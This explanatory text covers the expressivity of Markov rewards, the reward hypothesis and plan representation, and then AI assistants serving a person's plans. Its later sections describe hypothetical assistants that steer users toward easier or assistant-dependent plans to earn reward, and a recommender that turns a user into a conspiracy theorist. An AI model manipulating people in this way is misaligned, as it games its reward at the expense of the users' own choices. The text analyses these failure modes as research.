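An ideal agent may also have to deal with people who cannot calculate as it does. If the traveller whose wife meets his plane were an ideal agent who switched flights whenever another became slightly better, she could not work out where he would be, however well he had reasoned. He could count her wasted journeys among the disadvantages of switching, and would then switch less often. But she would still need to know when the disadvantages outweighed the benefits, and it would be easier for her if he chose a flight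 and kept to it.

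## Which plans can a reward function express?

The Tileworld agent that solves a Markov decision process keeps no separate record of its goals, so its designer can convey them only through the rewards. Reinforcement learning agents learn high-reward policies by trial and error, and many researchers in the field assume that the right rewards can convey any purpose. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal.

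If the hypothesis is true, a designer can convey an adopted plan by choosing the right rewards. This is a stronger claim than saying that some utility function fits the plan, which is true of almost any behaviour, because a reward function has to build up the value of a policy from separate steps. The usual kind, a Markov reward, depends only on the current step.

### Plans that leave something open

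Suppose a woman plans to walk from her home to a mountain hut and back, and can take either a north path or a south path in each direction. If the state records only whether she is about to leave home or about to leave the hut, she has four policies. "North-south", for example, means going out by the north path and returning by the south path.

A designer can easily convey a complete plan through rewards. For the north-south plan, the designer gives a reward of 1 for taking the north path out, 1 for taking the south path back, and 0 for anything else. The north-south policy earns 2, and every other policy earns less. A partial plan is harder to convey because several policies may carry it out, and the designer needs rewards that make all of them earn more than any policy that doesn't.

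Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study this problem by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises reward. They distinguish the task from the rewards Alice uses to convey it, and consider three forms the task might take.

| What Alice specifies | When a reward function expresses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Every acceptable policy has a higher expected total than every other policy | Use the north path at least once |
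| A partial ordering of policies | The expected totals follow the ordering | North-north is better than south-south |
| A partial ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length) | The total rewards along the trajectories follow the ordering | Best is to reach the hut within thirty steps, and next best a halfway shelter within twenty |

A partial plan corresponds most closely to a set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues allow two standards for expressing such a set with a reward function. The strict standard requires all the acceptable policies to tie for best, while the looser one lets them differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.

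The plan to use the north path at least once meets only the looser standard. If each walk along the north path has a reward of 1, north-north totals 2, north-south and south-north total 1, and south-south totals 0, so the three acceptable policies all score higher than the unacceptable one. To make those three tie, Alice would have to reward both outward paths equally and both return paths equally, but then south-south would tie with them too.

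There are 15 ways to choose which of the four policies are acceptable, if at least one must be. On the strict standard, Markov rewards can express 9 of them, those in which any permitted way out can be combined with any permitted way back. On the looser standard, they can express 13, all except the plan to return by the same path and the plan to return by the other one.

### Return by the route you took out

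Suppose the reward for walking out is a on the north path and b on the south path, and the reward for walking back is c on the north path and d on the south path.

| Policy | Total reward | Returns by the same path? |
|---|---|---|
| North-north | a + c | Yes |
| South-south | b + d | Yes |
| North-south | a + d | No |
| South-north | b + c | No |

The totals for north-north and south-south add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for north-south and south-north. If each policy that returns by the same path had a higher total than each policy that does not, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no choice of a, b, c and d expresses the plan, even on the looser standard. Discounting makes no difference, because it multiplies c and d by the same factor. Dividing the paths into smaller steps makes no difference either, because the rewards for those steps still add up to one number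 for each path in each direction.

Abel and colleagues prove their main theorem with an example of the same structure, in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. The theorem states that, for each of the three forms of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. They also show that their example remains inexpressible for any discount factor and any probabilities of moving between the states. In another of their examples, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

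Alice can still get the walker to return by the same path if nothing unexpected happens. If she rewards the north path in both directions, the best policy is north-north, which carries out the plan. But suppose a rockfall closes the north path in the morning and workers clear it by the afternoon. The walker goes out by the south path and comes back by the north path, because returning by the north path still earns 1. The plan required her to come back by the south path, so this reward function passes the expected-course test but fails the change test.

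Alice can fix this by adding the outward path to the state, so that "at the hut, having come by the north path" and "at the hut, having come by the south path" are different states. She can then give a reward of 1 for leaving the hut by the path the walker came on. North-north and south-south each earn 1, and the other two walks earn 0. Like redescribing an outcome as "went home, as planned", this puts a fact about the past into the description of the present.

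Sometimes the state already shows which way the walker came. If she left markers beside the path and wants to return the same way to collect them, a state that records where the markers are also shows her route, and Alice can reward her for each marker she collects.

The larger state also makes new policies possible. Suppose a friend decides the outward path by tossing a coin. If the state is just "at the hut", the walker can only plan to return by the north path or by the south path, and either choice matches the outward path half the time. If the state also includes the outward path, her policy can match it every time. However, as in Tileworld, the number of states can grow quickly, because each further choice between two paths doubles the number of outward routes to record.

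### Finding the rewards, or showing that there are none

Abel and colleagues also give methods for finding suitable rewards. For a set of acceptable policies, the method first calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if Alice discounts. The policy's expected total is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. The rewards are the unknowns, and each requirement that one policy have a higher total than another is a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin.

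The method only has to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. If the plan is to return by the same path, north-north must beat north-south by at least a margin m, so a + c must be at least a + d + m. This means c must exceed d by at least m. South-south must also beat south-north by at least m, so d must exceed c by at least m. Both can hold only if m is zero or less, so the method reports that no reward function expresses the plan.

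This takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, which computer scientists usually count as efficient. But the size includes the list of acceptable policies. If a plan leaves twenty choices open, with two options for each, more than a million policies carry it out, so writing the list may be harder than finding the rewards. Abel and colleagues also prove that if the rewards can take only finitely many values, a version of the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for it.

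A designer may need one reward function that works in several environments. When the environments share their states and actions, the same methods can find such a function if one exists. However, Abel and colleagues show that a task can be expressible in each environment separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. Alice therefore has to know which environment Bob will act in, or at least which environments are possible.

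Abel and colleagues estimated experimentally how often Markov rewards fail to express a set of acceptable policies. Most of the environments had four states and three actions, which gives 3⁴ = 81 policies. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used their method to check whether each set was expressible. In nearly every setting, some sets were not. More sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the strict one, and fewer were expressible when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

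These results show that Markov rewards fail in more than a few specially built examples, but not how often they fail for the plans people make, since people don't choose their acceptable policies at random. For example, someone who plans to reach the hut by noon accepts many policies that share an obvious feature, and a reward for being at the hut at noon may express that plan well.

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from the rewards that the method produces. The agent moved around a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another, and it slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were so cautious that an agent next to the fire would choose a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. Over 50 runs, agents trained with the designed rewards quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents that got 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering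 the fire ended up with policies close but not identical to the acceptable ones. The comparison favours the designed rewards because Alice used the acceptable policies to calculate them.

### An instruction for a situation that never arises

The walker's larger state also leads to a different kind of failure. For example, she might go out by the north path under either of two policies.

| Policy | Way out | Return if she came by the north path | Return if she came by the south path | Total reward |
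|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | North | North | South | 1 |
| Always north | North | North | North | 1 |

Only the "match" policy includes the full instruction to return by the path she came on. But a walker who follows either policy never arrives by the south path, so both policies produce the same walk, and every Markov reward gives them the same total from the start state. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state the agent never reaches.

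Opinions differ on whether this is a fault in reward functions. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a task inconsistent if it accepts one policy and rejects another that visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often, and excludes such tasks. Someone who cares only about what happens can reasonably do the same, but the two policies correspond to different intentions. One walker is settled on coming back the way she went, and the other on the north path. Roy's two bombers differed similarly, which he showed by adding a chance event to the tree.

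The same device works here. If there is a 1% chance that a closed path will force Alice to go out by the south path, "match" still earns 1, but "always north" earns 0.99. Alternatively, she could require the better policy to have the higher value from every state, not just the start. Abel and colleagues consider this standard but prefer the simpler one.

An instruction for a situation that never arises can also affect what happens if other people know about it. For example, the farmer's neighbour knows that he would return her help. In a Markov decision process, her response cannot depend directly on his policy, so a designer would have to include something she can detect, such as his sincere assurance, in the state or the actions.

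### When preferences over histories give a Markov reward

Abel and colleagues showed that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, but did not characterise those tasks in general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) approaches the question through preferences. The agent in the paper ranks histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and gambles over histories. It prefers one policy to another if, from some point on, it always prefers the gamble over histories that the first policy produces. Two policies that produce the same histories are therefore equally good, which rules out preferences about situations that never arise.

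The derivation starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which require the agent's ranking of gambles to be complete, to have no cycles, and to satisfy independence and continuity. Together they imply that each history has a utility and that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility.

This is already enough to define a reward of some kind, because the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the agent's history. If a history has a utility of 0 at the start, 2 after one step and 5 after another, the rewards are 2 and 3, which add up to the final utility. For the walker, suppose the utility stays at 0 until she gets home and then becomes 1 if she returned by the same path. Her only reward then comes when she gets home, and it depends on which path she took out.

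Such a reward is history-dependent, and calculating it may require a complete memory of the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. To get a Markov reward, they add an axiom called temporal indifference. They state it as indifference between two gambles, but it is easier to follow in utilities. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two possible continuations, and let γ(t) be a discount factor from 0 to 1 that may depend on the step. The axiom then requires that

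u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So adding the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between their utilities, but it cannot reverse it. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, then u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(A). The step's reward is u(t), the utility of the step alone, and repeating the calculation for the rest of the history gives a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference has this form if and only if it satisfies the four older axioms and temporal indifference.

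The walker violates temporal indifference. Let A be a history that starts at the hut and returns by the north path, and let B be one that starts there and returns by the south path. After an outward walk by the north path, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). After an outward walk by the south path, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so u(A) must be less than u(B). Changing the outward path reverses her preference between the two ways back, which no discount factor of 0 or more can do. Bowling and colleagues use the same reasoning to diagnose Abel and colleagues' two-action example.

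They also separate what the designer observes from what the agent observes. A designer who follows the walk on a map can calculate the reward from the whole route, even if the agent knows only that it is at the hut. The theorem then applies to the designer's preferences and observations. The designer can therefore express the plan as a reward, but an agent that forgets its outward path still cannot follow the plan when someone else chooses that path.

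### Markov reward and separability

Temporal indifference is close to the "memoryless" axiom that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed in 2022, under which an agent prefers A to B after a step exactly when it prefers A to B without that step. Bowling and colleagues show that, given the four older axioms, the two are equivalent if the discount factor may be any positive number.

The memoryless axiom resembles separability, the requirement to choose as one would if the tree began at the current choice. Bowling and colleagues mention dynamic inconsistency but do not discuss McClennen or resolute choice, so the parallel is an interpretation of their result. The parallel is also imperfect, because an agent can satisfy separability without having a Markov reward.

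Hammond attaches consequences to the ends of a decision tree, and a consequence may be that the walker "returned by the path she came on". When she reaches the hut, she can rank the consequences still open to her without considering the path she didn't take. She then satisfies separability and independence but still violates temporal indifference. Under separability, her choice can't depend on branches she can no longer reach. Under a Markov reward, it also can't depend on the branch she took, except through information in the state about that branch.

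In Raiffa's urn, a resolute agent with the common Allais preferences goes wrong at an earlier stage. After she draws a white ball, her choice depends on the prize she would have won if she had drawn an orange one.

| Chooser | What her later choice depends on | History-dependent reward? | Markov reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker who returns by the same path | The path she took | Yes | Only if the state includes the path |
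| Resolute chooser with Allais preferences | A prize on a branch that did not occur | No | No |

The bottom row assumes that a history records only the balls drawn, the choices made and the prizes won. If it also recorded the prize on offer for an orange ball, a utility function over histories could fit her choices in both trees. Bowling and colleagues describe a condition, sequential consistency, that captures this case more closely than temporal indifference does. It follows from independence and requires that the best way to continue a history not depend on pasts that never happened. Bowling and colleagues find it much harder to reject than independence, although Machina and McClennen both have reasons for rejecting it.

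Machina's example of the mother shows how a Markov reward affects the choices of someone whose past matters. Suppose the state records only that she still has the treat. Tossing the coin earns 2, handing over the treat earns 10 and ends the episode, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

| What she does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Hands over the treat at once | 10 |
| Tosses once, then hands it over | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 |
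| Tosses twice, then hands it over | 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.9 |

These rewards make one toss better than none, but they also make two better than one, and she does best by tossing for ever. Changing the numbers does not help, because if handing over the treat earns g, one toss beats none only if a toss earns more than 0.1g, and two tosses beat one under the same condition. If the state also records whether she has tossed, a designer can reward only the first toss. Tossing twice is then worth 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1, less than the 11 for tossing once, so she stops after one.

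Some plans that call for resolve are easy to express. A simple Markov reward can express the plan of the woman who wants to watch one episode and then go back to work, as long as the state records how many episodes she has watched. The first episode earns 1 and the second earns −2, so watching none is worth 0, one is worth 1 and two are worth −1. An agent with these rewards stops after one episode because its rewards stay fixed, whereas the woman's ranking changes after the first episode. The theorems assume a single ranking of histories, so they leave open which of her rankings the rewards should express, and whether having adopted the plan determines the answer.

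### Several rewards with limits

A designer can also use more than one reward function. Miura studies agents that receive several rewards at each step, where a policy is acceptable if it keeps the expected total of each reward above a set limit.

Two reward functions are enough to express the walker's plan, even if the state doesn't record which path she took out. The first gives 1 for going out by the north path, −1 for returning by it, and 0 for taking the south path in either direction. The second gives the same rewards with the signs reversed. Both totals must be at least 0, which happens only if she returns by the path she took out.

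| Policy | First total | Second total | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-north | 1 − 1 = 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
| South-south | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| North-south | 1 | −1 | No |
| South-north | −1 | 1 | No |

In effect, the limits require her to use the north path as often on the way back as on the way out. Miura expresses Abel and colleagues' example in a similar way, by setting an upper and a lower limit on how much the agent uses one of its two actions. He also proves that if every policy gives a definite action in each state, a designer can express any consistent task with some set of rewards and limits. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

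The result does not extend to policies that involve chance. Suppose the walker tosses a coin to choose her path out and again to choose her path back. She returns by the wrong path half the time, but on average she uses the north path equally often in both directions, so both of her expected totals are 0 and she meets the limits. No other rewards or limits could exclude her while allowing both north-north and south-south, because for any reward her expected total is halfway between theirs. Miura's general condition, which covers this case, is that rewards with limits can express a task only if no unacceptable policy is an average, in this sense, of acceptable ones.

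Limits on averages also conflict with the axioms behind expected utility. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which an agent must maximise one reward while keeping the average of another at or above 0. Its preference between two gambles reverses when each is mixed equally with the same third gamble, which violates the independence axiom. This happens because the third gamble can make up for a shortfall in one of the original gambles, so that their mixture meets the limit.

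### Memory, logic and thresholds

Researchers have proposed many other ways to specify what an agent should do. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 of them in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, but only for policies that depend solely on the current state.

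One option is a reward machine, which adds a small memory to the reward function. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and events move it between them. The reward depends on these moves as well as on what the agent does. For the walker, one internal state records that she went out by the north path and another that she went out by the south path, so the machine can reward the matching return. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that such a machine keeps just enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward back into a Markov one, so that ordinary learning methods work again. The paper also extends reward machines to rewards that vary by chance, which the original version could not represent.

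Finite memory limits the plans that a reward machine can express. Suppose a farmer plans to return every favour his neighbour does him, however many there are. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can keep track of only a limited number of unreturned favours. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) presents an extension that can count, so it can handle such tasks.

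With linear temporal logic, a designer instead writes a formula using terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The formula is either true or false of everything the agent does over time, and the agent maximises the probability that it is true. One such formula is "If you go out by the north path, return by the north path, and likewise for the south path". But a formula cannot rank one failure as worse than another. A designer may want the walker to come back by the same path if possible, and otherwise by the other path rather than spend the night at the hut. This requires three levels of preference, and Subramani and colleagues show that temporal logic cannot strictly rank three policies whose results are certain.

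The logic also fails to distinguish small from large daily risks of failure in plans with no end date. Suppose someone plans never to smoke again, and has an independent 1% chance of lapsing each day. The chance that she gets through n days is 0.99ⁿ, which falls towards 0 as n grows. The formula "never smoke" therefore gives her a value of 0, as it would if she had a 50% chance of lapsing each day. Only a policy with no chance of a lapse gets 1. A reward machine with discounting cannot produce such a jump, because a small change in the policy changes the value only slightly. Which of the two is better depends on whether one cigarette would be a small setback to the person's plan or the end of it.

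A designer can also express the walker's plan by applying a function to her total reward. If she gets 2 for going out by the north path, 1 for returning by it, and 0 for taking the south path in either direction, then north-north totals 3, north-south 2, south-north 1 and south-south 0. Because every walk has a different total, the designer can give totals of 3 and 0 a value of 1 and the others a value of 0. Subramani and colleagues use this kind of coding to prove that a function of the total reward can express everything that a utility function over whole histories can. They acknowledge that the proof relies on allowing any function, however irregular.

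If the designer applies the function after averaging over chance events, rather than before, it can express a threshold, such as making a result at least 50% likely and treating any higher probability as equally good. The painter's filter did this by allowing only options with at least a 50% chance of a properly painted room. No utility function over histories can express such a threshold, because an agent that values a result at all will always prefer to make it more likely.

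Some formalisms penalise how an agent distributes its choices. With a penalty for acting at random, an animal between two equally good bales of hay does better by always choosing the left bale, or always the right, than by tossing a coin. A Markov reward cannot produce this ranking, because tossing a coin has the same expected reward as always choosing either bale. The penalty favours a definite choice without favouring either bale, but it doesn't require the animal to have chosen before it is time to eat.

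Subramani and colleagues find that five formalisms can each express an ordering that the other four cannot: reward machines, temporal logic, penalties of this kind, functions applied after averaging, and average reward over an unlimited future. Average reward over an unlimited future, for example, is useless for a single walk, because anything that happens only once has no effect on the average. They also argue that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement and not a theorem, because they did not study how hard the formalisms are to optimise.

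### Rewarding the steps of a plan

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) relates these results to how people represent goals. It compares a reward function to a sentence, and the ordering of policies the function produces to the sentence's meaning. The paper overstates the limit on Markov rewards by saying it holds in every finite environment. The 2021 theorem is only that some environments contain inexpressible tasks. In an environment with one state and two actions, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by rewarding the acceptable actions equally.

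On this view, two reward functions can look different but have the same meaning. Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she runs faster than the day before. If she loses nothing by running more slowly, she can earn more by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up than by getting steadily faster. The robot that kept returning to the hall to climb the stairs again had the same problem.

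Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to reward intermediate steps without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Suppose the robot's only reward is 2 for reaching the attic, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 1 for the stairs and 0 for the hall and attic.

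| Step | Original reward | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to stairs | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stairs to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −1 |
| Stairs to attic | 2 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

From the stairs, going straight to the attic is now worth 1. Returning to the hall, climbing the stairs again and then going to the attic is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.62. The robot still gets an immediate reward for climbing the stairs, but it no longer gains by going back to climb them again.

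Reward functions with the same meaning can also differ in how useful they are for planning. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the goal of cooking at home more. Both may lead to much the same behaviour, but cooking at home is a better starting point for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. This matters for the deliberation test because the theorems on Markov reward concern only how policies are ranked. Two reward functions that rank policies identically therefore count as equivalent, even if only one of them would lead a person to start looking for a recipe.

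Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience can be expressed as some kind of preference. The painter's case gives a reason to doubt this, because her ranking of policies can be the same before and after she settles on Saturday. A designer with only a reward function expressing this ranking could not tell whether the painter had made up her mind.

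## What must an AI system represent to serve a person's plan?

An AI assistant often has to help carry out decisions that its principal, the person it serves, has already made. Suppose a woman decides in September to cycle to work throughout October. Her assistant has learned how much she likes each way of getting there, and every morning it proposes whichever scores higher.

| Morning | Cycling | Driving | What the assistant proposes | What she wants from it |
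|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 6 | Cycling | Help with cycling |
| Drizzle | 5 | 6 | Driving | Help with cycling |
| Ice | −20 | 6 | Driving | A chance to reconsider |

Driving scores higher than cycling on both the drizzly morning and the icy one, and the scores are accurate. She would enjoy the drive more in the drizzle, but she knew in September that October would be wet and decided to cycle anyway. The proposal to drive therefore annoys her when it drizzles, though it helps her when there is ice.

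Keeping quiet unless driving led by a wide margin, such as 10, would work on these three mornings, but the assistant could go wrong on others. She might want to hear about a small change she had not foreseen, such as roadworks that make the ride slightly worse than the drive for the rest of the month. She might not want to hear about a larger advantage she had already taken into account, such as a colleague's standing offer of a lift.

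The assistant therefore has to represent what she wants, what she has decided, and when she would want to reconsider. Each can change while the others stay the same. She might come to enjoy drizzle without deciding anything, or extend her plan into November without enjoying the rides any more. She might also ask for warnings about fog as well as ice while still intending to cycle.

Few designers make these distinctions, according to *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a survey of research on systems that create things together with their users. The survey suggests calling something a desire if the system may weigh it or set it aside, and an intention if the system must satisfy it but may choose the means. In almost all the papers surveyed, the system acts on whatever the user communicates without distinguishing desires from intentions. Such a system would treat "I'd like to cycle this month"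 and "I've decided to cycle this month" alike.

### What an assistant can learn by watching

A designer who cannot write down what a person wants can have the AI assistant infer it. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment, but only the person knows her goal. The assistant has to infer it while helping her.

One common method is inverse planning. For each goal the person might have, the assistant calculates how likely someone with that goal would be to act as she did. It then applies Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

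P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The calculation requires a model of how people choose. Researchers usually assume that people are nearly rational, meaning that they mostly take the best option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If cycling is worth *d* more to the woman than driving, then in one version of this model she cycles with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ).

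Suppose a new assistant starts watching her in October. It initially assigns equal probability to her liking riding in drizzle (*d* = 2) and disliking it (*d* = −1). Under the model, she has a 0.88 chance of cycling on a drizzly morning if she likes it and a 0.27 chance if she doesn't. She cycles on three drizzly mornings in a row. The likelihoods are 0.88³ ≈ 0.68 and 0.27³ ≈ 0.02, so the assistant becomes 97% sure that she likes riding in drizzle.

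This mistake does no harm in October, because it stops the assistant from proposing the car. But in November, after her plan has ended, the assistant tells her to take the bike in drizzle when she would rather drive.

The designer could add a third possibility, that she dislikes drizzle but has decided to cycle, and so cycles 95% of the time. If all three possibilities start out equally likely, the same three rides leave a 55% chance that she has decided to cycle, a 44% chance that she likes drizzle, and a 1% chance that she dislikes it and has no plan. More drizzly rides in October would only slowly show which of the two likelier explanations is right, because she would usually cycle under either one. She could settle the question immediately by telling the assistant what she has decided.

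### Inferring a plan from words and actions

An assistant can do much better if it uses what the person says as well as what she does. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes one such assistant, called CLIPS. It assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind, covering both her own actions and the assistant's, and that her instructions mention only part of it. A large language model estimates how likely she would be to use her exact words if she had a particular plan. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals she might have.

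In one problem, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant must infer that she wants three of each. In another, a player asks for one red key but needs two to reach a red gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

CLIPS is designed not to treat its own actions as evidence of the person's plan. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that she was pursuing a goal for which she needed no help. Similarly, an assistant that had booked the cyclist a parking space should not treat the booking as evidence that she plans to drive.

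Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with coloured keys, doors and gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table compares the average probability that CLIPS gave to the person's true goal with the averages for versions that used only the person's words or only their actions.

| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
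| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

One hundred human participants averaged 0.67 on the puzzles. No method could reach 1, because some problems did not contain enough information to identify the goal.

Each plan that CLIPS infers is a nearly optimal policy for reaching a goal, not an intention in Bratman's sense, and the assistant keeps refining it as the situation changes. If the cyclist's goal is to get to work, CLIPS will predict that she drives when it drizzles. If her goal is to get to work by bike, CLIPS will help her cycle in drizzle but also on ice, because nothing else would achieve that goal. It cannot ask her which she would prefer, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left clarifying questions to future work.

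### Do people persist in ways these models leave out?

The mistake about drizzle would matter little if people seldom kept to a plan after a better option appeared. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used simple computer games to test whether people keep to their plans in this situation. In most of the games, a player moved a hungry figure across a 15 × 15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants. The researchers asked players to use as few steps as possible and did not mention plans or commitment. For comparison, they ran a model that maximised expected reward in a Markov decision process, with some random error.

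In the first experiment, 50 students each played ten games. They knew that the figure would sometimes drift off course at random. In the last game, however, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a player stepped towards one restaurant and away from the other, the program pushed the figure in the opposite direction, which left the other restaurant closer. Most players still went to the restaurant they had first headed for, and none of them reported noticing anything unusual about that game.

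Other games had a fork between two equally short paths. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both restaurants within easy reach. A player who cares only about the number of steps has no reason to favour either path.

| Situation | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift leaves the original restaurant further away | 35 of 50 go there anyway | 0 of 50 |
| Drift leaves both restaurants equally far away | 19 of 20 go to the original one | 11 of 20 |
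| Fork after four steps, laboratory | 86% take the path to a single restaurant | No preference |
| Fork after four steps, online | 64% take that path | No preference |
| Fork at the start, online | 34% take that path | No preference |

Players who had taken a few steps tended to give up their freedom to change restaurants, while online players who met the fork immediately tended to keep it. To check that the map's shape did not cause this, the researchers moved the restaurants slightly so that both stayed within reach on either path, and the preference disappeared.

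In a further experiment, 20 players collected dots. Each time they reached one, a new dot appeared, so they always chose between an old dot and a new one. When the two were equally far away, players chose the old one more often and set off towards it faster. When the old dot was five steps further away, they still chose it 17% of the time, but they chose the new dot only 4% of the time when it was the one further away. This suggests players had often settled on their next dot before reaching the current one.

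Cheng and colleagues consider two explanations for why people persist. People may do so to save the effort of planning again, but this fits poorly with the games, since an empty grid requires little planning and players who met the fork at the start preferred the path that left them more to work out. People may instead have a habit of making their intentions easy for others to read, even when nobody is watching. Consistent with this, an inverse-planning program recognised the players' destinations sooner than the model's in the games with forks. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation, although a follow-up study found that players persisted more when someone watched them.

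Cheng and colleagues advise caution about using reward-maximising models to approximate human planning when people have conflicting desires. In their results, inverse planning worked well for predicting which restaurant a player would reach. But if a player headed for the further restaurant, an inverse-planning model that assumed near-rational choice would infer that she preferred the food there, although the instructions made the two restaurants equally good.

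The players' movements in the experiments show what they had settled on, but not whether they wanted to persist or when they would have wanted to reconsider. The players were trying to use few steps, so many of them might have welcomed a message saying that the other restaurant was now closer. An assistant that learned to respect their persistence could therefore serve them worse than one that ignored it.

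### Rewarding whatever plan she adopts

Suppose the cyclist tells the assistant her plans. A designer could add her current plan to the state, just as adding the outward path let a Markov reward express the walker's plan. If the designer also gave the assistant a reward of 1 when the cyclist completes her plan, the assistant would stop proposing the car on drizzly mornings.

But in September, she is still choosing between cycling every day, which she has a 60% chance of keeping up, and cycling only on Fridays, which she has a 90% chance of keeping up. If left alone, she will choose to cycle every day. The assistant can talk her into the easier plan, but doing so lowers utility by 0.1.

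| What the assistant does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Lets her choose cycling every day | 0.6 |
| Steers her to cycling on Fridays | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The assistant does better by steering her as long as the penalty for steering is less than 0.3. It earns the reward for a completed plan whether or not she would have chosen that plan herself.

The designer could make the reward depend on how much each plan is worth to the person. If cycling every day is worth 1 to her and cycling on Fridays is worth 0.5, steering her to Fridays earns only 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. But the assistant then gains by steering her to any plan with a high enough expected value. If swimming before work is worth 1.2 to her and she has a 75% chance of keeping it up, talking her into it earns 0.75 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.8. The reward is the same whether this is good advice or persistent lobbying that she never asked for.

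The designer could instead reward the assistant only for improving her chances, by subtracting the probability that she would complete her chosen plan without help. Steering her to Fridays then earns 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.1, while servicing her bike, which raises her chance of cycling every day from 0.6 to 0.7, earns 0.1. The assistant no longer has a reason to prefer easy plans, but it now has one to prefer plans that need an assistant. Suppose she has a 50% chance of keeping up a complicated training programme alone and a 90% chance with daily reminders. Steering her to it earns 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.3.

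### Whose evaluation should count?

Steering someone towards an easier plan is one case of a wider problem, which is that an AI system's actions can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem by giving each state of a person's mind its own reward function. Her state of mind includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions. It can include a plan she has adopted, because a woman who has decided to cycle will rate a proposal to drive differently from one who hasn't.

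In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he values being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once the theories have influenced him, he values being shown more at 100. If the system maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time of each action, then over three steps it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him conspiracy theories and 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 for leaving him alone, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

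Adding Bob's state of mind to the state does not solve this. The designer still has to decide which of his states of mind to use when evaluating each action, and using the current one produces exactly this result. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding the whole history lets a reward express whatever the designer decides, but this does not help the designer decide.

They compare eight ways of making it. The right-hand column applies each one to the cyclist.

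| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant steers her towards attitudes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Hers at the end of October | It persuades her by then that giving up was right |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | It holds her to cycling after she has good reason to stop |
| Natural shifts reward | The ones she would have had without the assistant | It gets no credit for helping her reach a better view |
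| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, if the assistant leaves her attitudes to develop as they would have without it | It can do very little, since even a weather warning may change her mind |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring the future | It offers the car because that pleases her this morning |
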